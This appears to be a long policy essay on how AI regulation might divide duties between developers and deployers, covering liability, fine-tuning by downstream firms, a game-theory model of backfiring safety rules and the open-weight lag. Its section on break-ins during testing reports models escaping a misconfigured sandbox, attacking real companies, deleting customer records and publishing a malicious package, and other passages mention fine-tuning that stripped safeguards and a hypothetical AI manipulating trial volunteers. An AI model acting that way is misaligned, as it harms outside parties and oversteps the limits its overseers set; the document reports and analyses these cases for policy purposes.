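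However, nobody can undo an open release. Buytaert, who says he is firmly in favour of open weights, accepts that publication could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. He would let a government block a release if clear evidence showed that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country or website. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but he believed there would eventually be one.

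Howard's hope that many defenders will outmatch a few attackers is reasonable for software, where a programmer can fix a flaw and distribute the fix within days. It is less reassuring for biology, where defenders may need to develop and manufacture a vaccine. For such cases, he proposes securing the laboratories and equipment. He concedes that making every benchtop DNA printer safe would be a big job, but says it would be smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers. He would also require organisations to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and to undergo audits before making some of these connections.

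### Laws that already apply

An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a computer program makes the choice. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (2025) recommends that Congress state explicitly that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and competition law all apply when somebody uses AI. It also recommends giving enforcement agencies the staff, money and technical expertise to bring cases, without which existing law gives people little protection in practice.

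The Trump administration adopted part of this programme in its March 2026 *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, the framework recommends that states should not regulate AI development, penalise a developer when a third party breaks the law with its model, or unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it. The framework would therefore restrain new state rules for deployers as well as developers, and leave much of the regulation to older laws.

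Republicans did not all agree on developers' liability. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a 300-page draft bill that differed from the framework on this issue, according to the National Law Review. A user's misconduct is also hard to separate from a developer's own fault, a difficulty reflected in the title of Tran's (2026) analysis, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* If a chatbot coaches a teenager through a crime, a lawyer could attribute the crime to the developer's careless design or to the user's misconduct. Under the framework, a state's power to act might depend on which explanation a court accepted.

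Existing law works best when there is a wrongdoer and the authorities can reach that person. A fraudster who writes to hospital staff from abroad under a false name is already a criminal, but that does not protect the staff. Other harms have no wrongdoer. When a model leaves an allergy out of a patient's summary, nobody has committed fraud or meant to discriminate.

a16z itself accepts some exceptions. Its Roadmap supports extra protections for children and would have developers of the more powerful base models publish basic facts, such as who built the model, what period its training data covers and what it is for. It also suggests that a federal office test models for abilities that matter to national security, including help with biological weapons and evading human control. And the firm's podcast recommends focusing on harmful uses "until AI's marginal risks are better understood", which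 makes the policy provisional. These concessions are modest, but they mean that even a leading advocate of regulating uses now wants the government to look at models.

### A job advertisement in Texas

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a new use-based law can reach much further than its supporters intend. Their example is House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. The bill aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that made decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to services such as banking, insurance and healthcare, or to opportunities such as a job. Its duties depended on how a system was used, but they did not fall on deployers alone. Developers, distributors and users would all have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments.

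The difficulty lay in the word "decision". The bill defined it as anything that could have a material effect on access to the opportunity, or on its terms. Consider an employer that posts a job advertisement on a social network:

1. The network's algorithm chooses which people see the advertisement.
2. Someone who never sees it is unlikely to apply, so the algorithm arguably affects access to a job.
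3. Employment is one of the opportunities that the bill covers.
4. The employer is using the algorithm, so it would plausibly have to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for it.

The employer did not build the algorithm, cannot inspect it and may not think of posting an advertisement as using AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the duties might also apply to an employer that used a language model to help draft the job description, if the result differed meaningfully from what the employer would otherwise have written. They think such a law could cover millions of harmless uses, and report that at least a dozen states had considered bills with the same basic framework.

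Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the employer in their example as a small business, but a larger employer would fit better because, by their own account, the duties on users applied only to corporations that the federal Small Business Administration does not class as small. They present their reading of the law as plausible rather than certain, and expect that an employer would have had to rely on judges to reject it as absurd. A legislature could rule out this reading by covering only systems that make or largely determine the final choice.

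The underlying concern is reasonable. An algorithm that showed engineering jobs mainly to men would affect women's chances of getting them, and the women would never know. But the social network could measure and correct this, while the employer could not. The example is a reason not to give a duty to a party that can't carry it out, and a law about developers could make the same mistake.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about adoption. A company that must answer technical questions about every AI system may avoid AI, or let only senior managers decide how staff use it. They cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who finds that the economic benefits of general-purpose technologies often come from widespread, decentralised use. How far this objection applies to Howard's advance audits depends on how many systems they cover. It applies much less to Perault, who also wants no new paperwork for deployers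 and relies instead on legal action after someone has been hurt.

### Paying for harm afterwards

Liability after harm appeals to opponents of regulation because it doesn't require anyone to predict risks or file paperwork. But its supporters disagree about who should pay.

a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* would presume that users are liable for the output they prompt. An injured person could overcome the presumption by showing that the developer was at fault, for instance because it had deliberately designed a product for wrongdoing. The guide confronts the obvious objection, that a developer can change a model and a user cannot, so the developer may be the least-cost avoider. It replies that many of the developer's precautions would be too broad. Suppose an application refuses to produce illegal material but sometimes gives in after repeated manipulation. To bring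 that risk close to zero, the developer might have to refuse whole subjects or restrict how people phrase requests, and every honest user would get a worse product. This is a fair correction, since lost usefulness is one of the costs of avoiding harm. It supports a case-by-case comparison, however, and a presumption against users decides most cases before anyone makes one.

The guide also suggests caps on damages and a deadline for claims after a product's release. It would have each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault. If a court found a bankrupt notes company 60 per cent responsible for a $1 million injury, the patient would lose $600,000, even if the developer and the hospital could pay.

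Weil wants developers to be liable. Under current negligence law, he argues, an injured person must usually show that the developer neglected an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If someone jailbroke a model to run a huge scam, the developer would probably escape liability as long as it had carried out the standard tests, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The court would not consider whether releasing the model was reasonable, just as a court hearing a car accident case considers whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil would therefore apply strict liability, as the law does to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. Developers would then have a reason to use their superior knowledge of their models to prevent harm, even where accepted best practice falls short.

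Ordinary damages still fail to deter the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer could pay at most $50 billion, including its insurance, and its work had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm would be $5 billion a year, but the developer's expected payment would be only $50 million. A precaution that cost $100 million a year and removed the whole risk would save society fifty times its price, but the developer would save money by doing without it. If the law capped damages at $1 billion, the expected payment would fall to $1 million. Weil rejects caps for this reason. He says they make sense if liability exists mainly to compensate victims, as it does for nuclear power plants in the United States, but not if it is supposed to prevent catastrophes.

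Weil's remedy is to make developers pay for near misses, by having courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer risked. He imagines an AI system that has to recruit volunteers for a trial of a risky drug and, when honest methods fail, manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. The harm is small enough for a company to pay for, but it shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable system with that tendency might do far worse.

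Whether this works depends on how often near misses occur. If there are a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, the same developer should expect one near miss a year, and a penalty of $5 billion each time would make it bear the full expected harm. If there are only ten, it should expect one near miss in a hundred years, and each penalty would have to be $500 billion, ten times what the developer could pay. Weil acknowledges this limit. A system clever enough to behave well until it could do serious damage would produce few near misses, so the remedy is weakest against the kind of risk that most worries advocates of regulating developers. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and he says researchers still need to develop methods for this.

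Insurance will probably not make companies pay for the harm they do unless the law makes them liable for it (Weil and Arnold, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025). Some opponents of state regulation would also limit liability. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, to whom Weil responds in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), supported a federal moratorium on state AI rules partly because differing liability rules could hurt small developers. Removing both regulation and liability would leave little of the use-based position except the prosecution of users.

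Ramakrishnan, writing alone in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability can also discourage developers from investigating or disclosing poorly understood risks, because they fear lawsuits. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and favours strong regulation before harm occurs. a16z's guide proposes protecting developers that promptly report failures to a federal agency. This would partly address the problem by encouraging companies to report what they find, but companies that chose not to look would have nothing to report.

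Weil lists other cases that liability handles badly. Nobody could sue over the general spread of misinformation. A judgment is hard to enforce against a foreign developer with no assets in the country where the harm occurs. And if one developer publishes research that leads its rivals to rush out careless products, people injured by those products have no realistic claim against the developer that published the research. He still considers liability the best tool for most of the problems AI creates. But if near misses turn out to be rare, he says, governments may need to require approval for models as a backstop, as they do for medicines.

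## The case for duties on both, and what happens when only one side is regulated

A law that covers only developers does not address risks that arise in use, such as hospital doctors signing AI-written drafts without reading them, and one that covers only hospitals leaves out the theft of a model. Advocates of dividing the duties would therefore regulate both developers and deployers, making each responsible for what only it can know and change, and would require them to share the information others need. The EU's AI Act already divides duties roughly this way.

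### Knowledge and control in different hands

For the clinical-notes product, the developer's duty might be to test how often its model gets numbers wrong, reduce the rate where it can and give the notes company the results. The notes company would add an automatic dose check, measure how many errors still get through and tell the hospitals. The hospitals would make sure that doctors read the drafts, and would report the errors they find so that the notes company and the developer can correct them.

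*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that holding an organisation accountable for a risk makes sense only if it both knows about the risk and has control over it. A bank may control how it uses an AI system but not know about a failure that the developer saw in testing. The paper gives three reasons why the bank might not know about a risk. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential, a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the way several companies' technologies interact and appear only once the bank starts using them.

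A duty to share information solves only the problem of confidentiality. Suppliers also need a duty to test, because they can't disclose risks they don't know about. If the danger comes from combining components, somebody has to test the assembled system, which the developer of one component can't do.

The paper proposes keeping the regulated firm, such as a bank, mainly responsible, but having regulators take more account of what its suppliers contributed to the risk. Microsoft, which funded the research, sells AI to such firms. It would benefit from leaving them mainly responsible, but not from the added attention to suppliers.

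Shared duties can waste money if the law gives several parties the same job, as in the hypothetical dose-error example. This objection is weaker where the parties' precautions serve different purposes, or where each party can make a few improvements cheaply but further ones would be expensive.

Companies can also use shared responsibility as an excuse not to manage risks themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that software suppliers in the United States have sometimes left customers to manage risks over which they had little practical control. A law that divides duties therefore has to specify who does what, because if it only declares everyone responsible, the company with the best lawyers will probably do the least to manage the risks.

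### Companies that modify models

Duties are hardest to assign to companies in the middle of the chain, between developer and deployer, because they can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. GovAI's paper on downstream developers, by Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. In another, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 act on harmful instructions, and evaded the checks meant to prevent this.

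Modification can also make a model more capable. According to GovAI, Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they examined raised test scores by more than using five times as much training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The number of companies able to modify models also grew quickly. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers do this, went from about 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Yet GovAI found surprisingly few verifiable cases of a modified model causing harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification was the cause.

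GovAI sets out three options for lawmakers, which they could combine.

**Governments could regulate the companies that modify models.** These companies might have to register, update the developer's documentation, test the modified model and restore any safeguards they had weakened. A regulator could then stop a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer to act. But a company that can only access the model over the internet may be unable to find or repair a fault it introduced. Small companies might leave the market because of the cost, or ignore the rules because they don't expect an inspection.

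**A law could require the upstream developer to limit modifications.** The developer might have to vet customers, watch for fine-tuning on data about biological or chemical weapons, or block any fine-tuning that uses more than, say, a tenth of the compute used to train the original model. It could also leave a margin in its own safety assessment for improvements others are likely to make. Many developers say they already do some of this, so a law could build on existing practice. But a cautious developer might forbid useful modifications, or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove it was monitoring them. A company might set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. Many of these measures are also impractical for open-weight models.

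Governments could instead rely on guidance and tort law, the law under which injured people sue. This would keep regulation narrow and let courts deal with risks that no legislator foresaw. But companies can ignore guidance, and an injured person may be unable to prove which company was careless.

GovAI recommends starting with voluntary guidance for both upstream developers and those who modify their models. When a government regulates upstream developers, it should require them to consider how others might modify their models and to guard against the most dangerous modifications where they can. Governments should also investigate whether harms involving AI came from modified models, and regulate the modifiers only if these measures are not enough.

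Even then, GovAI's proposal would cover only companies that modify an already regulated model. The company would also need to have knowingly and significantly altered the model's safeguards, or have other reason to believe that its changes could create an unacceptable risk. It would then have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

This is a sensible way to avoid regulating thousands of harmless projects, but it could miss companies that weaken a model's safeguards by accident, which the experiment on harmless data showed can happen. Such a company might have no reason to suspect a problem, though under GovAI's scheme a warning from the upstream developer could give it one. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the developer's duty to pass on what it knows, because without it the rules would be hardest to apply to companies that did the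 least wrong.

GovAI's paper assumes that governments will regulate upstream developers, so its conclusions aren't independent evidence that they should. It also leaves out organisations that use a model without modifying it, such as a hospital that buys the finished notes product.

### Agents built by several companies

AI agents, which take long series of actions with little human supervision, make it harder to decide where one company's responsibility ends and another's begins. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, with better models, better oversight tools and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters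 of *The Wall Street Journal*, however, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

Anthropic could have trained the model to resist manipulation. Whoever connected it to the shop's money could have limited its spending. The newspaper's staff were the ones who could see what it was doing from day to day. A spending limit would have been an easy way to prevent most of the loss, but it would not have made the model harder to manipulate in its next deployment.

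Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a model's developer cannot foresee every risk that arises once another company gives the model particular tools and deploys it in a particular setting, so risk management has to continue during use. They also think that some problems are better solved in the model. For example, stopping an agent from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable there than through dozens of overlapping filters built by other companies.

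*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* adds that a person who gives an agent a goal leaves it to choose the means, which can include recruiting other AI systems, some of which may be untrustworthy. The chain behind the notes product is fairly stable, so the hospital, the notes company and the developer could list their duties in contracts. An agent that recruits other systems during a task may bring in a company that none of them has dealt with and that has received no warnings.

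European law has begun to require AI companies to share information. Under a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, a company that adapts an existing system to a high-risk use becomes its legal provider, and the original provider must help it comply. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, this help includes technical documentation, an account of the system's known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system to a high-risk use. This exemption is fair to a company whose customers ignore its instructions, but it also gives every provider a reason to include such a clause in its terms.

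Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that disclosure duties are not enough when responsibility is spread across many parties. The case of the recruited agent supports this conclusion, because a company can only inform parties it knows about. For agents, the deployer probably also needs a duty to limit what the system can do and whom it can involve.

### A game between a developer and a specialist

Regulating one company can also change how another behaves. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* using a game, which in economics means a simplified situation where each party does what is best for itself, taking into account how the others will respond.

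Their game has a developer and a specialist, which is a downstream developer such as the notes company. It goes as follows:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's model, for the specialist's finished product, or for both.
2. The developer builds a model with some level of safety.
3. The specialist adds as much safety as it chooses, and the product goes on sale.
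4. The two companies share the revenue.

Either company can refuse to take part, and then both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing they spend money on. Each company's gain is its share of the revenue minus the cost of the safety it supplies:

- Developer's gain = *δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²*
- Specialist's gain = *(1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²*

Here *β₀* is the safety of the developer's model and *β₁* is the safety of the finished product, so the specialist adds *β₁ − β₀*. Each unit of safety in the finished product earns revenue *r*, and the developer receives a share *δ* of that revenue. The numbers *c₀* and *c₁* set how expensive safety is for each company. Cost rises with the square of the safety a company supplies, so doubling the safety quadruples the cost.

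Suppose that *r*, *c₀* and *c₁* all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Each company then earns half a unit of revenue for every unit of safety it supplies, and it stops adding safety when the extra cost would exceed the extra revenue. The developer therefore supplies 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the finished product has a safety of 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and gains 0.1875.

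Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49 and requires nothing of the developer. The product already exceeds this floor, but the rule lets the developer stop contributing to safety. The specialist then has to provide the whole 0.49 itself, which costs it 0.2401 and earns it 0.245. It complies because keeping 0.0049 is better than nothing. The developer receives 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it had before, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

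This strategy worked only because the floor guaranteed that someone else would do the work the developer left out. Without the floor, if the developer had supplied nothing, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the developer's gain would have dropped to 0.125.

A fall of 0.01 is small, but the formulas show that any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 would reduce safety, and one just above 0.375 would reduce it by nearly a quarter. A floor below 0.375 would change nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on it.

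The paper's own proof assumes that the companies agree a new revenue split after they learn the rule, and that they choose the one with the largest combined gain. With a floor of 0.49, the developer then takes 351/400 of the revenue, or about 88 per cent. The developer and the specialist each contribute 0.245, so safety again falls to 0.49. Safety therefore falls whether or not the split is fixed, but the developer stops all safety work only when it is fixed. The specialist still does badly, because its small share of the revenue only just covers its costs.

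A real specialist might demand more. Laufer and colleagues therefore simulated 49,686 games with various floors and splits, and compared three ways of bargaining, including one that maximizes the worse-off company's gain. Under each of the three, regulation reduced safety in at least one case.

The paper also proves a general theorem for a fuller version of the game, in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety and the cost again rises with the square of the effort. If both companies would invest in both qualities without regulation, there is always some safety floor that reduces safety when applied to the specialist alone. The theorem covers games in which safety work lowers the cost of performance or leaves it unchanged, and some in which it raises that cost. It shows only that a harmful floor exists. The paper largely leaves to future research how wide the range of harmful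 floors is and how far safety falls within it.

### Stricter rules, and rules for the developer

The simple game gives very different results when the floors are higher or apply to the developer. With the equal split and the same costs, the formulas give:

| Rule | Developer supplies | Safety of finished product | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
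| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Specialist must reach 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety. It also makes the developer do slightly more for safety than before, because otherwise the specialist would lose money and leave. But the developer does only enough to keep the specialist in business, and takes all the profit.

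Laufer and colleagues found that regulating the developer alone never reduces safety. In the example, a floor of 0.5 on the developer raises the safety of the finished product to 0.75, since the specialist still adds its usual 0.25. The developer pays for much of the improvement, while the specialist collects half of the extra revenue. If the floor rose above about 0.68, the developer would lose money and withdraw, so regulating the developer alone could not raise safety much beyond 0.93.

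With floors of 0.5 and 1.0, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. A rule that only takes choices away can help them because each company pays the full cost of the safety it adds but receives only half of the revenue, so without the rule both supply too little. Promising each other to do more wouldn't solve this, because the specialist acts last and would save money by breaking its promise once the developer had kept its own. The developer can foresee this and won't make the extra effort unless regulation holds both companies to their promises.

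Dividing the work also saves money here. One company would have to spend 1.0 to reach a safety level of 1.0 alone, while two companies that supply 0.5 each spend 0.5 in total. For the dose errors, by contrast, one cheap check was enough. Which case is more realistic depends on the risk.

Regulating both companies doesn't prevent a fall in safety if the developer's required minimum is too low. With floors of 0.1 for the developer and 0.49 for the specialist, the developer would supply exactly 0.1, and safety would still fall to 0.49. A floor of 0.25 for the developer would prevent this, although it is no more than the developer supplies without any law. A statute that only requires developers to continue their present safety work may therefore stop them from cutting back when lawmakers also place duties on companies downstream.

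Yildirim (2026) reported the research, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, under the headline *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. The headline is broader than the theorem. In the game, a weak rule for the developer alone does no harm, and neither does a rule for the specialist that is weak enough for the developer to ignore. A rule does harm when it sets a minimum standard slightly below what the market already provides and applies mainly to the specialist. Lawmakers rarely know where that level is, which is a reason to be cautious about modest rules for deployers and their suppliers, but not a reason to have no rules.

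### Where the game differs from real AI

Laufer and colleagues offer no measurements from real companies, so the game's value depends on how well its assumptions fit the risk in question.

It treats safety as a single number to which both companies can contribute. If each can do the other's safety work, the developer can save money by leaving some of it to the specialist. This may be true of ordinary errors in a medical note. But a developer could not count on the specialist to fix a habit of deception that a model learned in training, so it would be less tempted to neglect that problem.

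In the game, the specialist can only add safety, but in practice fine-tuning can also remove it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for further study. This limitation matters most for the finding about regulating developers alone. If a specialist can damage the safeguards it receives, a strict rule for the developer no longer guarantees a safe product, and the case for a duty on the specialist becomes stronger.

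In the game, the specialist also knows exactly how much safety the developer has supplied. A real notes company may have to rely on what the developer tells it. If it overestimates the model's safety, it will add too little and may break the law without knowing. Requiring the developer to publish its test results would make real companies behave more like the ones in the game. That would help the specialist meet its floor but would not stop the developer from doing less.

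Customers in the game pay more for a safer product. Hospitals would probably pay for fewer dose errors, since they bear some of the consequences, but few customers would pay extra to stop a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen. If customers pay only for performance, neither company invests in safety without regulation, and according to the paper, regulation then can't make matters worse. The backfiring effect is therefore a bigger concern for the everyday quality of AI products than for the catastrophic risks that motivate most proposals to regulate frontier developers.

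Enforcement in the game is perfect, but GovAI expects some downstream companies to ignore rules if they think punishment is unlikely. The damage depends on what the developer believes about enforcement. If the developer knows that nobody enforces the floor of 0.49, it will carry on as before and safety will stay at 0.50. If it wrongly expects the regulator to enforce the floor, it will supply nothing, the specialist will add only 0.25, and the product will be half as safe as it was without the law.

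The main proofs also assume one developer and one specialist. In one of the paper's examples, a developer sells to specialists in three fields, such as healthcare, law and finance, and setting the same floor for all three specialists reduces safety in every field. But the developer still has no competitors. A notes company that could easily switch suppliers might leave a developer that cut back on safety, and this risk would discourage the developer from cutting back. Laufer and colleagues list competition among their open questions.

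Companies might also solve part of the problem themselves. In the game they can agree only on how to share revenue, but real companies can also write a minimum level of safety into a contract and sue if the other side falls short. That would make their promises believable without a regulator. The paper acknowledges that other kinds of contract could give different results. Contracts would be less useful where safety is hard to measure, because a court would struggle to tell whether anyone had broken them.

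Finally, the game includes only the two companies' gains. In the example, floors of 0.5 and 1.0 give them the largest combined profit. Laufer and colleagues suggest that such gains may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. But they could break even with floors as high as 1.0 and 2.0, and the public may want more safety than the companies would choose. Suppose each unit of safety also spares other people harm worth 1, as much as customers pay for it. The best level of safety for everyone would then be 2.0, twice the level that suits the companies. If the harm to outsiders were greater, a floor at the best level would drive both companies out of the market, which might be the right result for a product that could cause a catastrophe.

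## How much control developers have in practice

In Laufer and colleagues' game, the specialist has no product without the developer's model. A real notes company can often download a free model instead, perhaps from a country outside its own government's authority. How well duties on developers would work therefore depends on how many companies can build a dangerous model, whether it can cause harm before anyone deploys it, and how soon other developers catch up.

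### How many developers are at the frontier

Few companies build the most capable models, as advocates of regulating developers say. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capability score for each model. In its data from May 2026, at least four companies had a model within five points of the highest score: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. At least three more, the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had one within ten points. For scale, eight points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, released about eight months later.

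The number of companies that can reach a fixed level of ability, however, grows quickly. GPT-5 scored 150 when OpenAI released it in August 2025. By May 2026, at least six companies had a model that scored 150 or more. If 150 had been the threshold for danger, a regulator would have had several times as many developers to supervise within nine months, including some in China.

Reaching a given level of performance also takes less computing power over time. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with about 5.8 × 10^24, little more than 1 per cent as much. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, but Kimi K2.5 also scored within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the estimated compute.

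Some of this progress may depend on the leading developers. In a joint November report on Chinese AI models, the US House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect the output of American models and reproduce their abilities. If so, an American developer that detects such accounts can slow its followers down, but it can't stop them from learning in other ways.

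### Break-ins during testing

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models under test had entered real organisations' computer systems. OpenAI reported on 21 July that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of the model repository Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to search the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found, and a longer assessment it published in September added a fourth.

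All four happened in exercises where a model has to break into a machine and retrieve secret information. Anthropic's instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, which an outside company, Irregular, had built, did have internet access because it was misconfigured.

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. In four runs it attacked the real one, reached a database of customer records and deleted some of them.
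- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public repository for the Python programming language. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get into a database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when its written reasoning concluded that the target was real.
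- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task.

Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which a government tester, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

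Anthropic could have prevented its four incidents, but a rule for deployers would not have helped because no hospital, bank or other deployer was involved. Anthropic lists several precautions that it and Irregular missed, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs during them. Clear instructions about which systems the model was allowed to attack might also have helped. Because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do, they ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks, so testing was briefly more dangerous to outsiders than ordinary use would have been.

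Irregular also had some control. It neither trained the models nor used them in its own business, so a law that named only developers and deployers would reach it only through its contract with Anthropic. Proposals to have outside experts test every frontier model should account for this gap, since each new tester could also make mistakes. The victims could have done more as well. The attacks in the first three incidents relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and PyPI's own security systems removed the malicious package. But the developer had the most control, and only it could have changed both the tests and the model.

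Anthropic had control but did not know what was happening. The earliest incident took place in January, and Anthropic found it in August. The two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and its first search missed a set of records that contained the January case. A duty to report incidents would have achieved nothing during those months without a duty to look for them.

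Anthropic also had limited control over the models' behaviour. In July it attributed the break-ins mainly to the faulty set-up, but by September it had concluded that the models were partly to blame, because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and disregarded evidence that the systems were real. Its pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this severe. When it simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Further training seems to help, but Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and it is cautious about applying simulation results to the real world.

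Almost all of this comes from Anthropic's own account. The company deserves credit for publishing a less flattering explanation than its first, but it was free to choose what to investigate. It has given the independent evaluator METR access to the records and allowed its employees to share confidential information.

The incidents are strong evidence that developers should have a legal duty that begins before release, but weaker evidence that they could fulfil it.

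### How far behind the open-weight models are

Developers have less control over open-weight models, which they cannot monitor or withdraw after publication. Later modification can also weaken a model's safeguards. A developer that keeps its weights private can still intervene after release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse, though the number it missed is unknown.

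How much the loss of control matters depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best private ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several estimates of this gap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* cover only hacking. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) has also compared open-weight and private models.

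| Estimate | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | The best available | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
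| Barry, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show a clear trend. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months during most of 2025, while Epoch's estimate of the gap in general ability rose slightly. The gap also varies by task. UK AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about five months behind on short exercises, but in a simulated attack on a whole company network, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not at the frontier even then. Still, every estimate in the table is under nine months.

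GLM-5.3 shows the effect of a lag this long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), it was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

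Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and Barry's estimate suggests they may overstate how similar GLM-5.3 is to Mythos Preview. A lag of six or seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the private models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Fasano and Barry could both be right, since a model may catch up in one skill and remain behind in others. The true lag was also longer than the gap between release dates, because Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for weeks before releasing it.

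Open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself and limit the damage while OpenAI's private models were inside its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### American companies and Chinese developers

The two House committees cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, as examples of American companies that have adopted Chinese open-weight models. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the uses. The models appeal to companies because they are inexpensive, perform well and have weights that companies can adapt.

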